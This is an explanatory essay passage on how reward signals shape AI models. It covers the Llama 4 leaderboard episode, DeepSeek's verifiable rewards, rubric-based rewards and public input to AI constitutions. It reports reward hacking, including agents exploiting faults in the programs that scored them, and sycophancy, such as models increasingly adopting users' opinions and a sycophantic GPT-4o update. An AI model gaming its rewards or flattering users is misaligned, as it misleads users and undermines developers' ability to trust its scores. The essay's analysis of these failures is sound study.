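When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for the Maverick model, enough for second place. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that rating, not the version people could download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it later. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised for human preference, and they changed their rules. They also published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental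 version often won with long, chatty answers full of emoji.

This comparison is close to an experiment on what voters reward. The two versions belonged to the same model family, so much of the gap probably came from tone and presentation, though Meta has not published exactly how their training differed. Some voters may prefer a chatty answer to a casual question, so their votes were not necessarily wrong. But a developer who read the rating as a measure of general ability would have been badly misled.

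Later that month Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which criticised the site for letting some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. This is best-of-N selection with the voters as the reward model. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average, by luck alone. They also argued that a few large companies received most of the data from the contests, which they could use to train models to suit the site's voters.

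LMArena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors, that every developer could submit models for private testing, and that a company that chooses to test more versions is not treating others unfairly. They have a point about ratings inflated by luck, which fresh votes on the released version would gradually correct, but those votes would not remove an advantage gained by learning which style voters like best. Whether that advantage is a fault depends on whether the leaderboard should measure popularity or quality.

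### What laboratories reward now

One response to these problems is to rely less on learned rewards. DeepSeek did so in January 2025 with R1-Zero, a model trained to reason. The company used verifiable rewards for mathematics and code, and a reward for following the right format. DeepSeek said it avoided neural reward models because they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training and because retraining them takes extra resources.

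But DeepSeek still used preference rewards for the full R1 model, which also had to handle requests that no program can check. It added reward models for helpfulness and safety. According to a later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, the final stage of training ran for 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. This use of early stopping matches the remedy suggested by the experiments with gold models.

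Verifiable rewards have since become a common part of training, but they don't fix sycophancy. Two of the open models that Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, were trained on verifiable rewards after preference training. Sycophancy rose during this stage in five of six comparisons. Most of the increases were small, but OLMo 3's tendency to adopt the user's opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. The study was not designed to explain these increases. A reward for correct answers to mathematics problems doesn't cover how a model should respond to someone's political views, so nothing in that stage discourages agreement.

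Automatic checks also have loopholes. Several reports from 2026 describe agents that exploited faults in the programs scoring them. Those programs were not reward models learned from human preferences, so the reports are not evidence about the problems of learned rewards.

For tasks without a right answer, laboratories increasingly use written criteria. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses AI feedback based on a list of principles in place of human judgements of harmlessness. A rubric is more specific. It lists what a good answer to a prompt should contain, and a language model checks each item. If s_k is 1 when the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, the reward can be as simple as

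r = Σ w_k · s_k,

with weights w_k that the developer sets. A rubric might give 3 points for correcting a user's false claim, 1 for acknowledging their disappointment, and −2 for opening with praise. Unlike the weights inside a reward model, anyone who sees these can understand and dispute them.

Rubrics can still reward the wrong things. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model (2025) partly by having it judge its own answers against rubrics, which included a rule against opening with compliments to the user. Moonshot warned that its criteria may favour answers that sound confident even where the matter is uncertain, a bias also found in human raters. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using their flattery judge as a reward, because a model would learn to satisfy the way the judge applies their ten rules instead of becoming less sycophantic.

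Sharma, McCain and two colleagues wrote in January 2026 that training now often includes synthetic data generated from written specifications, but that human feedback still plays a central role. Two of the four work at Anthropic. The typical system now seems to combine several kinds of reward, which makes the GPT-4o failure more relevant because it came from how the rewards combined.

### Asking the public for rules

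Written principles raise the question of who writes them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, used Polis, an online platform that groups participants who vote similarly and looks for statements that every group supports.

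Polis measures this by multiplying the groups' levels of support. Suppose one group has three quarters of the participants and another has the rest. If 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one support a rule, its overall support is 72.5%, slightly more than that of a rule with 70% support in both groups. But the product is 0.18 for the first rule and 0.49 for the second, so Polis ranks the second much higher. Unlike pooling everyone's comparisons, this method protects minorities, but it can't help people who didn't take part.

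About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on each set. The two models performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Anthropic added only one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024.

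After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said that it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour, since one default cannot suit 500 million weekly users. In August 2025 it reported on a survey it called collective alignment, in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked answers to contentious prompts. The company compared their rankings with what its Model Spec would recommend, and the two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes to the Spec and turned down or postponed others.

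In both exercises, the company kept the final decision. People had a say in the rules, but not in how much weight training gives each rule, or the rules as a whole compared with a reward for pleasing users. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but that month's update was still sycophantic.

### What outsiders cannot check

Almost everything known about the causes of the GPT-4o failure comes from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment. Outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs reward contributed compared with the other changes, because OpenAI has not released the weights of the rewards, the ratings, or versions of the model trained without each change. The same is true of the goblins. Anthropic's study of user ratings is more detailed, but the conversations cannot be released for privacy reasons. Other researchers can therefore reuse its prompts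 and categories but cannot recheck its counts.

Outsiders can measure how a deployed model behaves, as Cheng and colleagues did, but they cannot infer from its answers whether a fault came from raters, a reward model, a rubric or the supervised examples. Researchers can trace faults to these sources in open models such as OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, but those models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems and have no comparable stream of user ratings. A company could settle much of the question of how user ratings affect sycophancy by training the same model with and without them. It could publish the difference without releasing any conversations.
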